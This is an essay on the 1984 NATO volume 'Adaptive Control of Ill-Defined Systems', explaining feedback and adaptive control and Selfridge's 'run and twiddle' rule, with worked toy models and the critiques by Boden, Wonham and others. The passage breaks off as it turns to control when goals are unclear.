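# "Adaptive Control of Ill-Defined Systems" (1984), edited by Oliver Selfridge, Edwina Rissland and Michael Arbib

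## The 1981 meeting, the book and the problem it set

*Adaptive Control of Ill-Defined Systems* (1984) is a collection of 21 chapters on how to control systems that nobody can fully describe, such as economies, living bodies and people who are still learning. Oliver Selfridge, Edwina Rissland and Michael Arbib edited it, and Plenum Press published it in New York as volume 16 of a NATO series on systems science. Most of the chapters began as papers at a NATO Advanced Research Institute, a working meeting of specialists. According to the library record of the proceedings, the meeting was held at Moretonhampstead in Devon, England, from 21 to 26 June 1981. NATO also paid for civilian science, and earlier volumes in the series dealt with fishing, urban policy and health services.

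All three editors gave the University of Massachusetts at Amherst as their address. Selfridge was best known for Pandemonium, a 1959 design for a machine that recognises patterns using many small programs called demons. Rissland trained as a mathematician, wrote a doctoral thesis on how people come to understand mathematical theories, and later became a pioneer of artificial intelligence in law. Arbib worked on theories of the brain, particularly on how animals and people use vision to guide movement.

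### Feedback and the knowledge it needs

Control engineers call the thing they want to control the plant. In a house with a thermostat, the plant is the house together with its furnace. The thermostat measures the temperature of the room, compares it with a desired value, the set point, and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold. This loop, from measurement to action and back to measurement, is feedback. A controller that measures such a gap and acts to shrink it is a servomechanism, or servo. (Some textbooks keep the word for controllers that follow a moving target, and call a thermostat a regulator.)

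Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, shows how much feedback can achieve with the example of a car that gains 10 mph for each degree the throttle opens and loses 5 mph for each 1% of uphill slope. A driver who wants 65 mph could set the throttle at 6.5 degrees and leave it there. The car would do 65 on the flat, but only 60 on a 1% slope and 55 on a 2% slope. A cruise control instead reads the speedometer and opens the throttle by 10 degrees for every 1 mph of shortfall. The size of the correction for a given error is called the controller's gain. With a gain of 10, the 1% slope slows the car by about a twentieth of a mile per hour.

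One small drawback is that the car now settles at about 64.4 mph on the flat. This controller opens the throttle only in response to an error, so some error must remain to keep the throttle open. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the website that accompanies Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, gives the usual fix, which is to add a second term that accumulates past error and keeps adjusting the throttle until no error remains.

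More important for the 1984 book, the cruise control needs little information about the car. Suppose the engine is weaker than expected, so that a degree of throttle adds 9 mph instead of 10. The fixed throttle setting now yields 58.5 mph, while the car with feedback slows by less than 0.1 mph.

So feedback can work even when much about the plant is unknown, and raising the gain can reduce the effect of that ignorance further. But the gain can't be raised indefinitely, because real plants take time to respond. A strong correction can take effect after the error has already shrunk, overshoot, and provoke a stronger correction the other way. A public-address system with the volume too high squeals because of a loop of this kind. Around 1840 George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, met the same fault in a governor meant to turn telescopes steadily against the Earth's rotation, and wrote that the machine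 "became perfectly wild". How much gain can be used depends on how the plant behaves over time, so the Pearson chapter says a mathematical model of the plant is necessary in all but the simplest cases.

A servo also works only as well as its measurement. The same chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch grew dangerously hot.

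### What adaptive control adds

A controller that suits a plant may no longer suit it once the plant changes. A robot arm handles differently when it picks up a load, and a spool of wire gets lighter as the wire runs off it. In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) describe the remedy as a second loop around an ordinary servo loop. The outer loop controls the servo's performance. It measures that performance (how fast oscillations die away, for instance), compares it with what the designers asked for, and changes the controller's settings to reduce the difference.

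By this standard, some controllers that change their settings are only half adaptive. Autopilots on commercial jets often look up their gains in a stored table by speed and altitude. Landau and colleagues class this as open-loop adaptation, since nothing in the system checks whether the new gains improved control. If the aircraft stops behaving as the table assumes, the method can fail.

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field to the autopilots of the 1950s. High-performance aircraft flew in a wide range of conditions, and constant gains would have confined them to a small part of that range. In 1957 Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. A year later Whitaker and colleagues published what engineers came to call the MIT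 rule. It uses calculus to work out how the error would change if a setting moved slightly, then moves the setting in the direction that shrinks the error, faster when the error is larger. The rule could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measurement, and from the 1960s onward control theorists replaced it with rules whose stability they could prove.

Those later methods still require a lot of knowledge in advance. Landau and colleagues' "fundamental hypothesis" of adaptive control is that, whatever the values of the plant's unknown parameters, some setting of a controller with a fixed structure will give the required performance. The adaptation then only has to search for that setting. In other words, the engineer knows the form of the equations but not the coefficients. They warn that an adaptive controller "is not a 'black box'" that can solve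 a control problem with no initial knowledge of the plant.

One of their examples shows what happens when the model's form is slightly wrong. The true plant has third-order dynamics, meaning roughly that it takes three numbers to describe its state at any moment, but the adaptive controller fits a second-order model, which uses two. Partway through the run, the plant's natural frequency, the rate at which it tends to oscillate, falls from 1 to 0.6 radians per second. A conventional controller with fixed settings performs badly. The adaptive one recovers after a period of readjustment, but a fast oscillation remains because its model is simpler than the plant. Filtering the data removes the oscillation and makes the adaptation a little slower. The mismatch in this example was mild, and the engineers had the plant's equations, which nobody has for an economy.

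The Soviet control theorist Feldbaum pointed out another difficulty in 1960. A controller that must learn about a plant while steering it has two conflicting jobs. It learns most by probing, or disturbing the plant to see what happens, but it steers most safely by being cautious. Annaswamy and Fradkov call the right mix of the two the grand goal of the field. One can state the problem exactly, but Landau and colleagues report that the solutions are too complicated to use except in very simple cases. A bad probe of a robot arm wastes a few seconds, but probing a national economy or a schoolchild means experimenting on people, under conditions that may never recur.

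### Where the editors thought the methods ran out

In their preface, dated March 1983, Selfridge and colleagues judge the techniques of adaptive control to be "well enough in hand" for the large class of systems whose dynamics mathematicians can analyse beforehand. That was a little generous. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, Rohrs and colleagues had shown in 1982 that the existing adaptive rules, including those with stability proofs, could not be relied on under modest outside disturbances or when the model left out part of the plant's dynamics, and fixing this occupied the field for much of the decade. But the fixes were for plants that engineers could mostly describe mathematically, and the editors were interested in other kinds of system.

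The preface to *Adaptive Control of Ill-Defined Systems* starts with systems built like clockwork, whose definite parts interact in definite ways, so that an analyst can predict the whole. It then describes systems that are less well defined but still allow a good model, such as a trained pilot in a well-built plane or the balance of electrolytes (the dissolved salts in body fluids) in a healthy person. Many other systems do not allow such a model, and the editors thought that a good number of those were worth controlling.

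The pilot is the most useful of these examples because the same person can be well defined at one time and ill-defined at another. An engineer can model a trained pilot doing a trained task. According to the editors, the model breaks down when the pilot uses the highest levels of judgement, or is learning and adapting to new conditions. If that is right, whether a system is ill-defined depends on what it is doing at the time and how much the would-be controller knows, rather than being a fixed property of the system. The preface gives no strict definition, but refers to systems that are not well defined or "may even be frankly unknown". The working sense is a system that the would-be controller does not know well enough to model, although some contributors understood the term differently.

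The editors' first reason why some systems are hard to model is that they involve people, who may act in ways so variable, so rich or so interactive that the only adequate model would be the entire system. They think this is probably true of people learning and growing up in a changing society. A model that large would not help a controller, who needs something smaller and faster than the real system to try out an action before taking it.

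The editors also blame the combination of many simple parts, which can defeat analysis even when each part is easy to understand. Thermodynamics offers hope, since it draws simple laws about heat and pressure from vast numbers of simply behaving molecules, but the editors suspect that this success may be unique in science. They write that schools of fish and economic models of simple consumers become intractable once they are made even roughly realistic. They offer this as an impression, without arguing for it, and it carries less weight than their point about people, though it does identify a separate obstacle.

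Their remaining reason is that several goals are in play at once wherever people act for reasons or engineers attribute purposes to a complicated machine. Some of these goals conflict and others support one another, and in real systems they all belong to hierarchies of goals, under the values of the designers and operators. This is a different kind of problem from the other two, since a city engineer could have a perfect model of the traffic and still not know whether to favour buses or cars. In the thermostat example the householder supplied the set point, but here it is unclear who supplies it or whether the people involved would agree on one. The editors thought the matter important enough to put at the front of the book, in *A Dialogue on Ill-Defined Control* (1984), which Arbib, Selfridge and Rissland wrote as a conversation between two invented scholars.

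The editors cover a broad range of systems, including human control systems in which the person is learning, complex communication networks (especially those with people in them), biological systems, economic systems, and combinations of people and machines. They widen the word "control" to match, so that it covers gathering data and improving one's understanding of a system as well as making decisions and acting on them. This makes success harder to judge, because it is much easier to tell whether a servo holds its set point than whether a research programme that has improved somebody's understanding of an economy has succeeded. The editors promise to assess the state of the art, propose new approaches and discuss possible applications, but they are candid that they have no general rules for controlling all such systems, or even most of them.

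The book's six parts reflect that breadth. The first, "Perspectives", contains the dialogue and four papers, including one on optimal control in economics. The second covers control theory and nonlinear analysis, and includes the control theorist W. Murray Wonham on internal models. The third, on artificial intelligence, has a contribution from Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and a paper by Thomas Dietterich and Bruce Buchanan on learning systems. The last three parts cover areas of application: motor skills, language acquisition, and development and evolution. The psychologist Lila Gleitman contributes to the part on language acquisition, and the final part includes Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, and John Holland, the originator of genetic algorithms. Selfridge's own paper, in the first part, is the shortest in the volume at six pages. It makes the book's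 boldest proposal, a rule named "run and twiddle" for improving a system without first understanding it.

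## Selfridge's case for controlling what one does not understand

In his chapter, *Some Themes and Primitives in Ill-Defined Systems* (1984), Selfridge treats "ill-defined" as a description of our ignorance. On this view, an economy is ill-defined because nobody has an adequate account of how it works, not because the economy itself is vague. The preface's example of the pilot fits this reading.

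Selfridge argues that a controller can start work before anyone understands the system well enough to write down the model that ordinary control theory requires. If the controller has an evaluation function, which measures whether things are getting better or worse, it can make a small change, keep going in the same direction while things improve, and try another direction when they don't. Selfridge calls this rule "run and twiddle", or RT. A long run of small improvements can amount to control, even if the controller never finds out why any of them worked.

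Run and twiddle requires much less than the adaptive controllers that engineers were building at the time, because it needs no equations. It does need some way of acting on the system, and an evaluation function that responds soon enough for a comparison of before and after to be informative. Both are easily available to a bacterium but may be unavailable to a finance ministry.

### From a bacterium to a moth

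The rule takes its name from how the gut bacterium *E. coli* swims. The cell rotates thin helical filaments called flagella. When their motors all turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When one or more motors reverse, filaments leave the bundle and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new direction. "Tumble" is now the usual term, but some biologists in the 1970s called it a "twiddle".

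According to Zhuang and Lo (2025), in *Decoding Bacterial Motility*, the bacterium can't steer towards food because its chemical sensing is too coarse in space. It detects changes over time. While the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, the cell's receptors hold down the production of a signalling molecule that makes the motors reverse, so the run lasts longer. When the concentration falls, the molecule builds up and a tumble becomes more likely. This requires only a very short memory and a motor that can reverse. Biologists call the resulting path a biased random walk. The cell never picks a good direction, but it spends longer going in good directions than in bad ones, so over many runs it moves towards the food.

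Modern measurements correct some of Selfridge's biology but do not affect the rule. He put the flagella at one end of the cell, gave runs of 10 to 20 micrometres and treated successive directions as largely unrelated. Zhuang and Lo describe 4 to 8 flagella spread around the body, and *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives a mean run of 35 micrometres and a mean turn of 68 degrees. If successive directions were unrelated, the mean turn would be 90 degrees. Selfridge's example of an attractant, the amino acid lysine, is also not among the seven strong attractants listed in *Chemoreceptors of Escherichia coli CFT073 Play Redundant Roles in Chemotaxis toward Urine*.

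Selfridge's next case is *Euglena*, a single-celled pond organism that swims towards light. It rolls around its long axis as it swims, and on the usual account a pigmented spot shades its light sensor once per roll when the light comes from the side. The timing of the shadow depends on where the light is, so *Euglena* can correct its course towards the light, whereas *E. coli* can only abandon a bad course and try another at random. *Euglena* has only one sensor, and gets the extra information by moving it.

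An ant has two antennae, so it can compare the scent in two places at once. If the scent is stronger on the left, the ant can turn left before it loses the trail. This is close to an ordinary servo, with the difference in scent between the two antennae as the error. The ant needs no more understanding of where the trail goes than the bacterium has of where the food is, but its corrections are much better aimed than the bacterium's.

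One rule is no longer enough for the male silk moth, which finds a female by her scent. Selfridge divides the moth's pursuit into four modes: search, following, recovery and recognising the goal. Before the moth has caught any scent, it has no signal that could get better or worse, so it has to search. Once it has the scent, it can follow it. But air breaks a scent up into patches, so a moth heading the right way will often lose it for a moment. Because the trail was there a moment ago and is probably close by, the moth then recovers it by searching locally instead of starting from scratch. The moth must also recognise the female when it arrives, or it would keep following a scent that no longer leads anywhere.

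These modes have different standards of success. Staying with the scent matters only when the moth is following one, because during search there is no scent to stay with. Something in the moth therefore has to switch between modes, and so change the standard by which the rest of its behaviour is adjusted. Run and twiddle alone has no way to do this.

### A worked model

A toy model, which does not come from Selfridge's chapter, illustrates how much the rule can achieve and how it fails.

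A creature sits on a line that slopes upwards to the right, where higher is better. It moves one step at every tick of a clock. Between steps it may twiddle, which means picking left or right at random, so half of all twiddles leave its direction unchanged. It twiddles with probability P1 after a step that made things no better, and with a lower probability, P2, after a step that improved things.

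Suppose P1 is 0.5 and P2 is 0.1. A climbing creature then reverses with probability 0.05 at each tick, so its uphill runs average 20 steps. A descending creature reverses with probability 0.25, so its downhill runs average 4. An average uphill run and an average downhill run together take 24 ticks and gain 16 steps, a net drift of about 0.67 steps per tick. In general the uphill runs average 2/P2 steps and the downhill runs 2/P1, which gives

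net drift = (P1 − P2) / (P1 + P2) steps per tick.

The assumption of a fixed chance of twiddling at each tick is reasonable for the real bacterium, at least when nothing is stimulating it. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that an unstimulated bacterium's probability of tumbling hardly depends on how long ago it last tumbled.

If P1 and P2 are equal, the drift is zero and the creature wanders. With both at 0.5, after 10,000 ticks it will typically be about 170 steps from its starting point, and it is as likely to be below as above. The creature with 0.5 and 0.1 will be nearly 6,700 steps up the hill. The only difference between the two is that the second twiddles less when things are improving.

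The evaluation doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the creature misjudges whether a step was an improvement with probability q, independently at each step. The drift is then multiplied by (1 − 2q). A creature that is wrong 40% of the time still climbs about 0.13 steps per tick, and needs five times as long as an infallible one to reach the same height. The rule works even when the judgements are only slightly better than chance, provided there are enough of them. This is probably the best argument for Selfridge's proposal, because nobody can expect to judge every change correctly in an ill-defined system.

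But if the evaluation is wrong every time, q is 1 and the creature drifts downhill at 0.67 steps per tick, as fast as it would climb if the evaluation were always right. The rule cannot detect the mistake, because by the creature's own measure things are improving.

The rule can also leave the creature near a minor peak. Suppose the line rises to a small summit, dips, then rises to a much higher one. Every step off the small summit leads down, so the creature soon turns back. With the same probabilities as before, each time it steps off the summit it has about a 0.9% chance of getting 20 steps down before it returns to the top. If the valley floor is 20 steps away, the creature will get across eventually. If it is 50 steps away, the chance is about 1 in 134,000 each time, and in practice the creature stays near the small summit. The height of the other summit makes no difference because the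 creature has no information about it. Run and twiddle can be expected to improve on the present state of affairs, but the result may be far from the best available.

### Loops that control other loops

A fixed pair of twiddling probabilities works better on some landscapes than on others, so it is natural to let another controller adjust them. Selfridge proposes hierarchies of adaptive loops, in which one loop controls another by changing its gain, integration time or evaluation function.

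In the toy model, the nearest equivalent to a servo's gain is P1, which sets how sharply the creature reacts to a change for the worse. Lowering P1 from 0.5 to 0.2 halves the drift on a steady slope, to 0.33 steps per tick, but raises the chance of getting 20 steps down from a summit from 0.9% to about 22% per attempt. The less reactive creature climbs more slowly and escapes from minor peaks far more easily, but it wanders off the highest peak just as easily. An outer loop could use the higher P1 while the creature is climbing and the lower one when it has made no progress for a long time.

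Integration time is how long a loop collects readings before determining whether things have improved. If a single reading is wrong 40% of the time, the majority of nine independent readings is wrong only about 27% of the time. But a creature that waits for nine readings may go nine steps in the wrong direction before it reacts, whereas in the original model a downhill run lasted only four steps on average. A long integration time suits a noisy system that changes slowly, and a short one suits a system that changes fast and gives clear readings. An outer loop can tune this setting too by trial and error, without any theory of the noise.

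Selfridge emphasizes the evaluation function most. Changing the gain or the integration time affects how well the inner loop performs its task, but changing the evaluation function gives it a different task. In the toy model, replacing "higher is better" with "lower is better" is enough to send the creature to the bottom of the hill. The outer loop can make this change without information about how the creature moves or when it twiddles. In the same way, a householder can control a furnace by changing the thermostat's set point without knowing how the furnace works.

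A hierarchy can work even though no level of it understands the whole system. Each loop needs only its own evaluation function and some way to influence the loop below. In the adaptive controllers of the time, the engineer decided beforehand what good performance meant, and the outer loop worked towards that standard. In Selfridge's arrangement, a higher loop can change the standard too. This leaves open where the top loop's standard comes from, since there is no higher loop to set it.

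### From organisms to economies and schools

Selfridge extends the argument from organisms to economies and education. Nobody can write an adequate model of either, but people can often agree that unemployment has fallen or that a child reads better than last year, and they can act on that. If *E. coli* can find food without a map, a government or a teacher might make progress the same way, by making a small change, watching what happens and continuing only if it helped. Much sensible administration already works like this. Another advantage is that small changes are usually easier to reverse than large ones based on a mistaken theory.

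The analogy is weaker than it looks, partly because a bacterium gets far more trials. With runs of about a second and tumbles of a tenth of a second, it makes nearly 80,000 runs a day. A finance minister with an annual budget would need 40 years to get 40 tries, and most ministers serve for less time than that. The toy creature could succeed while being wrong 40% of the time only because it took thousands of steps. A teacher is better placed, since a lesson can change from one day to the next, but the most important effects of an education may not show for a decade.

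It can also be hard to tell whether one's own action caused an improvement. Suppose the whole hill in the toy model is rising so fast that every step, left or right, leaves the creature higher than before. Because every step counts as an improvement, the creature twiddles with probability 0.1 whichever way it is heading, and its drift relative to the hill is zero. A government in a boom has much the same problem, because almost any policy seems to be working. To separate the policy's effect from the boom's, it has to compare the result with what would have happened without the policy, which requires a controlled experiment or at least a rough model of the economy. The bacterium mostly avoids this problem because the food around it changes little during a run.

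Real systems can also be adjusted in many more directions than left and right. In three dimensions, a direction picked at random is on average half as steep, up or down, as the steepest one. With 100 independent settings, the figure is about 8%, and it keeps falling as the number grows. Blind twiddling still works in principle, but it is slow in complicated systems, and a controller that knows something about which settings matter has a large advantage.

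These points narrow the claim that control without understanding is possible, but don't refute it. They limit it to systems where trials take few resources, results come back quickly and the evaluation function reflects the effects of the controller's own actions. Selfridge admits that his argument has limits, and it is better read as a proposal to start with a rule that is simple enough to build on and evidently works in nature.

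### The remark about perceptrons

Selfridge also dismisses perceptrons because he thinks they have nothing to do with purposes. A perceptron is an early kind of artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. When the output is wrong, a training rule shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have given the right one.

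The complaint has some force. A perceptron sorts inputs into classes that somebody else has chosen, and nothing in it corresponds to preferring one outcome to another. The bacterium's whole apparatus, by contrast, serves to get it to food. Selfridge thought the evaluation function was the most important part of an adaptive system, so a device that took its standard of correctness entirely from a teacher must have seemed irrelevant to him.

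It was a poor forecast. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, an efficient way to work out how the error at a network's output would change if any one of its weights changed slightly. Training then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers train today's large neural networks this way, through many small improvements on a measured objective, and often cannot explain how the resulting systems work. Selfridge was recommending something very close to this approach.

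Unlike run and twiddle, back-propagation calculates which direction to move in. In a network with a billion weights, a random direction would be on average about one forty-thousandth as steep as the steepest one. Engineers can calculate the steepest direction because they know every equation in the network, even when they don't understand what the trained network has learned. Some other methods are closer to run and twiddle. In 1992 Williams showed that a network whose units vary their outputs at random, and adjust their weights according to a single reward signal sent to all of them, will on average climb towards higher reward. Such a network learns considerably more slowly than one trained by back-propagation.

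## Where other contributors part from Selfridge

Selfridge's case rests on the idea that a system is ill-defined when nobody understands it well enough to model it. Boden (1984), in *Failure is Not the Spur*, sees a problem with either reading of this idea. If "ill-defined" covers any system that nobody has defined well yet, she argues, it is trivial. If it covers only systems that nobody could ever understand in a well-defined way, people will disagree about what counts as well-defined, and anyone who uses the term is also guessing how far human knowledge will reach.

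Boden's example is quantum physics. Schrödinger's wave equation is mathematically exact and determines how the state of an undisturbed particle will change. But from that state physicists can usually work out only the probability of each possible measurement result, and many people would call this a paradigm of ill-definedness. The Copenhagen school held that the uncertainty was in nature, while Einstein attributed it to gaps in what we know. So even someone with the right equations has to take a side in this dispute to say whether the system is ill-defined in the second sense.

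Selfridge takes the first reading, and could reply that it is less trivial than it looks. A doctor handles an undiagnosed disease differently, perhaps by treating the symptoms and watching what happens, even though "undiagnosed" is not a kind of disease. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a system is ill-defined knows that the design can't begin with the plant's equations. Selfridge could also stay out of the dispute about physics. The toy creature that misjudged 40% of its steps would climb at the same rate whether its mistakes came from chance or from ignorance, so the difference would matter only to somebody deciding whether to buy a better sensor.

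Boden's objection is probably a bigger problem for the book than for Selfridge. If ill-defined systems have nothing in common except that people don't understand them, there is little reason to expect a general theory of how to control them, just as nobody expects one cure for all undiagnosed illnesses. An economy and a child learning to talk may be hard to model for unrelated reasons. Selfridge's run and twiddle is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't rely on knowing why a system is hard to model.

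### The candle flame

The physiologist F. Eugene Yates was more worried about the word "adaptation". In *Biological Views of Adaptation*, Yates (1984) describes a candle burning at the bottom of a tall chimney with no air opening at its base. As someone lowers a baffle, or dividing plate, down the middle of the chimney, the flame leans steadily to one side. This sets up a circulation in which exhaust rises and fresh air sinks. The flame would die without it, so we may be tempted to say that the flame leans in order to "stay alive".

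Yates thinks this way of talking gains us little and risks confusion. He would keep "adaptation" and "intention" for truly complex systems, and refers readers to Selfridge's discussion of intentionality. He and Selfridge would probably agree about the flame, but complexity is an awkward criterion for adaptation. A 1950s autopilot that followed the MIT rule was far simpler than any living cell, yet engineers had good reason to call it adaptive.

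A better test, suggested by Selfridge's own ideas, is whether some part of the system registers how well things are going and changes the system's behaviour as a result. *E. coli* passes, because if a biologist disabled its receptors, it could still swim but would no longer make its way towards food. The flame has no such part. The movement of hot and cold air accounts for everything it does, and nobody could remove its "evaluation function" and leave it burning.

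This test requires some knowledge of what is inside the system, which the controller of an ill-defined system may lack. An economy that somebody steered out of a shock can look the same from the outside as one that, like the flame, would have settled without intervention.

### What a perfect regulator has to contain

Wonham's chapter, *Regulation, Feedback and Internal Models*, comes from a part of control theory that seems to contradict Selfridge. According to the internal model principle, a controller that regulates perfectly must contain a model of part of the world outside it. Bruce Francis and Wonham proved a version for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a more general version that needs only sets and functions.

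A leaking water tank (not Wonham's example) shows how the principle works. The tank loses 2 litres a minute. Once a minute the controller measures how far the tank is below the desired level, and adds *k* litres for each litre of shortfall. The level is steady only when the water going in equals the water leaking out, so

*k* × shortfall = 2, or shortfall = 2/*k*.

The tank settles 4 litres short with a gain *k* of 0.5 and 2 litres short with a gain of 1. With a gain above 1, the level swings up and down before it settles, and at 2 or more it never settles. Proportional correction alone therefore always leaves the tank more than a litre short.

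As with the cruise control, the fix is to add an integrator, a second term that accumulates past error. Suppose it adds a further 0.1 litres a minute for each litre in its running total of shortfalls. The system then settles only when the shortfall is zero and the total has reached 20, at which point the integrator supplies 0.1 × 20 = 2 litres a minute, the same as the leak. If the leak worsens to 3 litres a minute, the total rises to 30 and the tank fills up again without anyone changing the settings.

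The integrator is the "internal model" here. A constant leak stays the same from one minute to the next, and so does the integrator's running total when the shortfall is zero. However, the integrator models only constant disturbances. If the leak grows by 0.1 litres every minute, the tank settles 1 litre short, and the controller needs a second integrator to remove the remaining error.

Wonham's proof extends this reasoning to any regular pattern the outside world might follow. He assumes error feedback, meaning that outside signals affect the controller only when there is an error. While regulation is perfect, the controller therefore runs on its own. But the outside world may keep changing, and the controller can then hold the error at zero only if its internal steps reproduce those of the outside world.

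The result also requires that the whole system eventually regulate perfectly from any starting state, and that the controller's state carry enough information to tell the outside world's states apart, even while there is no error. Wonham then proves that the controller contains a faithful copy of the rule by which the outside signals change. He also argues that if perfect regulation survives a rich enough range of changes to the plant and the outside world, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model.

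Some conditions of this kind are unavoidable. Sontag (2002), in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, points out that a system whose output is zero for every input regulates perfectly but contains no model. Sontag rules out such cases by requiring the output to reflect sudden changes in the input, and describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own assumptions.

### How much of this Selfridge has to accept

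Selfridge could most easily reply that he never promised perfect regulation. The tank with a gain of 0.5 and no integrator stays 4 litres short, which is still far better than letting it run dry. Nobody expects a finance ministry to hold unemployment exactly at its target, and one that reliably made things a little better would be doing well.

The principle also requires less knowledge than its name suggests. The integrator needs to model only the leak, which it does with a single stored number, and it works even if nobody understands the model. Sontag's example is *E. coli*, the bacterium Selfridge uses. When the concentration of a chemical changes and then stays constant, the activity of the cell's receptors shifts and then returns to its usual level, so the cell is ready to detect the next change. In the mathematical model Sontag analyses, the total quantity of receptors changes at a rate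 equal to the gap between current and usual activity. The total is therefore a running sum of past gaps, which makes it an integrator.

This example supports both Wonham and Selfridge. Wonham's principle correctly predicts that the bacterium's sensing system contains a model, and the bacterium got that model through evolution, without anyone writing down an equation. But only the sensing is perfectly regulated. The swimming, which uses run and twiddle, just improves the bacterium's situation on average.

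Wonham writes that his version of the principle represents only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves adaptation and learning open. It specifies what a finished regulator must contain, but not how a controller might acquire it. Trial and error might find a good setting for an integrator, so on this point Wonham and Selfridge are mostly answering different questions.

A better argument for models concerns safety. Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, accept that models are virtually never exact, but identify two dangers in controlling an unknown plant. One is that nobody can tell in advance whether the objective is practical. A controller that uses run and twiddle has the same difficulty, since a long series of failures may mean either that it hasn't found the right change yet or that no such change exists.

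The other danger is that the system may become unstable, or produce extremely large signals, before the adaptation has converged on good settings. The leaking tank shows how this could happen with Selfridge's method. Suppose an outer loop adjusts the gain by trial and error to reduce the average shortfall. Every increase in the gain from 0.5 to 1.9 reduces the shortfall, so the loop keeps raising it, where an engineer with a model would have known to stop before 2. At 2.1, each swing in the water level is 10% larger than the one before. After 50 minutes, in a large enough tank, the swings would be more than a hundred times their original size.

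Selfridge could answer that the outer loop would detect that things were getting worse and go back. That would work in the tank if the loop checked every few minutes. Small steps also help, and Anderson and Gevers's remedy is to limit how far the controller may adjust. But they base the limit on the Vinnicombe metric, which measures how differently two systems will behave under feedback, so they need a model to decide how small the steps must be. Having a model seems to me a decisive advantage when a mistake is serious and the results arrive late.

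### Whether "better or worse" is enough information

Run and twiddle uses only one piece of information, whether things have improved. In *The Role of the Critic in Learning Systems*, Dietterich and Buchanan describe a component called the critic, which evaluates performance, as Selfridge's evaluation function does, but also works out which parts of the system deserve the credit or blame and recommends changes. The idea of a critic came from a general model of learning systems that Buchanan, Johnson and colleagues had designed to cover adaptive control, pattern recognition and artificial intelligence.

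The second task is often the hardest. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), named it the credit-assignment problem. A player who loses a long game has made dozens of moves, most of them perhaps good, and the result alone doesn't show which one caused the loss.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he developed at IBM from the 1950s, handled all three tasks. It judged a position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. To evaluate that judgement, it looked several moves ahead and computed a second score from the positions those moves could reach. The second score was usually more reliable, so the program treated the difference between the two as the error. To assign blame, it recorded which features tended to be present when the first score was too low or too high, then changed the weights accordingly. It also replaced features that repeatedly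 proved uninformative. The program could therefore learn from every move, without waiting for the end of the game.

Samuel's program could look ahead only because the rules of checkers are completely known, which gave it a perfect model of the game. Nobody has such a model of an economy, so Selfridge could fairly say that the critic works best on systems that aren't ill-defined. The method had a weakness even in checkers, because the program was comparing its scores with one another. A useless rule that gave every position the same score would have produced no error. Samuel partly guarded against this by keeping a fixed weight on being ahead in pieces.

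Minsky's chapter is titled *Adaptive Control: From Feedback to Debugging*. More than a decade earlier, Minsky and Seymour Papert had argued in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that solving new kinds of problem requires procedures for debugging. Gerald Sussman's HACKER, an MIT program of the early 1970s, shows what debugging adds to knowing only whether a result is better or worse. Asked to put block A on block B and block B on block C, HACKER first put A on B, then had to take A off to move B. It identified this as a familiar type of bug, in which preparing for one goal undoes another, and reversed the order of the steps.

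Trial and error would also have solved a two-step problem, but ten steps can be put in 3,628,800 orders. An order with one mistake may fail as completely as one with nine, so run and twiddle may get no sign that a change has helped. HACKER had to work out why its plan failed. It could do this because it had a complete record of the plan and an exact description of how blocks behave. This approach is limited in much the same way as Samuel's program.

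Holland's genetic algorithms come closer to solving the credit problem on Selfridge's terms. In *Searching Nonlinear Functions for High Values*, Holland treats adaptation in ecologies, economies and immune systems as a search through strings of ones and zeros, where each trial returns a single measure of performance. The search space usually has many local optima, like the minor peak that trapped the toy creature. A genetic algorithm tests a population of strings, copies the better ones more often, and makes new strings by combining pieces of old ones, with occasional random changes.

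Suppose 25 strings in a population of 100 begin with two ones. If those 25 score 12 on average and the whole population averages 10, copying in proportion to score will give about 25 × 12/10 = 30 such strings in the next generation, before recombination or random change. The algorithm never scores the opening pair by itself, but the pair still gets credit because the algorithm tests it in many different combinations. So an overall score can be enough to assign credit if there are enough variants to compare, as there are in a population of millions of bacteria but not in a country, which has only one economy to experiment on.

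Selfridge gave his own answer later, in a paper with Wallace Feurzeig, a co-creator of the Logo programming language. They observe that the result of a chess game carries at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. (Counting draws as a third result raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits.) If a player wins 90% of games and loses the rest, each result carries less than half a bit on average. If a modified chess program wins 55% of decisive games against its old version, it takes about 400 such games for its lead over an even score to reach twice the typical chance fluctuation. Subgoals, such as winning a piece or protecting the king, can inform every move.

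In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess without subgoals of this kind, from the rules and the results of games against itself. But it played tens of millions of games and searched ahead at each move to find better choices to learn from. Selfridge and Feurzeig's point about information still applies to a learner with few trials and no simulator.

Subgoals fit well into the hierarchy of loops that Selfridge proposed in 1984. An inner loop could use them to judge each move, while an outer loop used the results of whole games to adjust each subgoal's weight. The few bits of information in those results are much more useful for setting ten weights than for judging every move. But someone has to propose the subgoals, which takes some knowledge of chess. Subgoals can also be wrong in a particular case. For example, a program that always protects its queen will miss chances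 to win by sacrificing it.

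## Control when the goals themselves are unclear

A controller can use a critic or a set of subgoals to measure how well it is doing, but only against a standard that somebody has supplied. In chess, the rules supply that standard. The dialogue that opens Selfridge and colleagues' book is about what happens when nobody can supply one. According to Arbib and colleagues, its two scholars, A and B, express many of the views raised in general discussion at the Devon meeting, so neither represents a particular editor.

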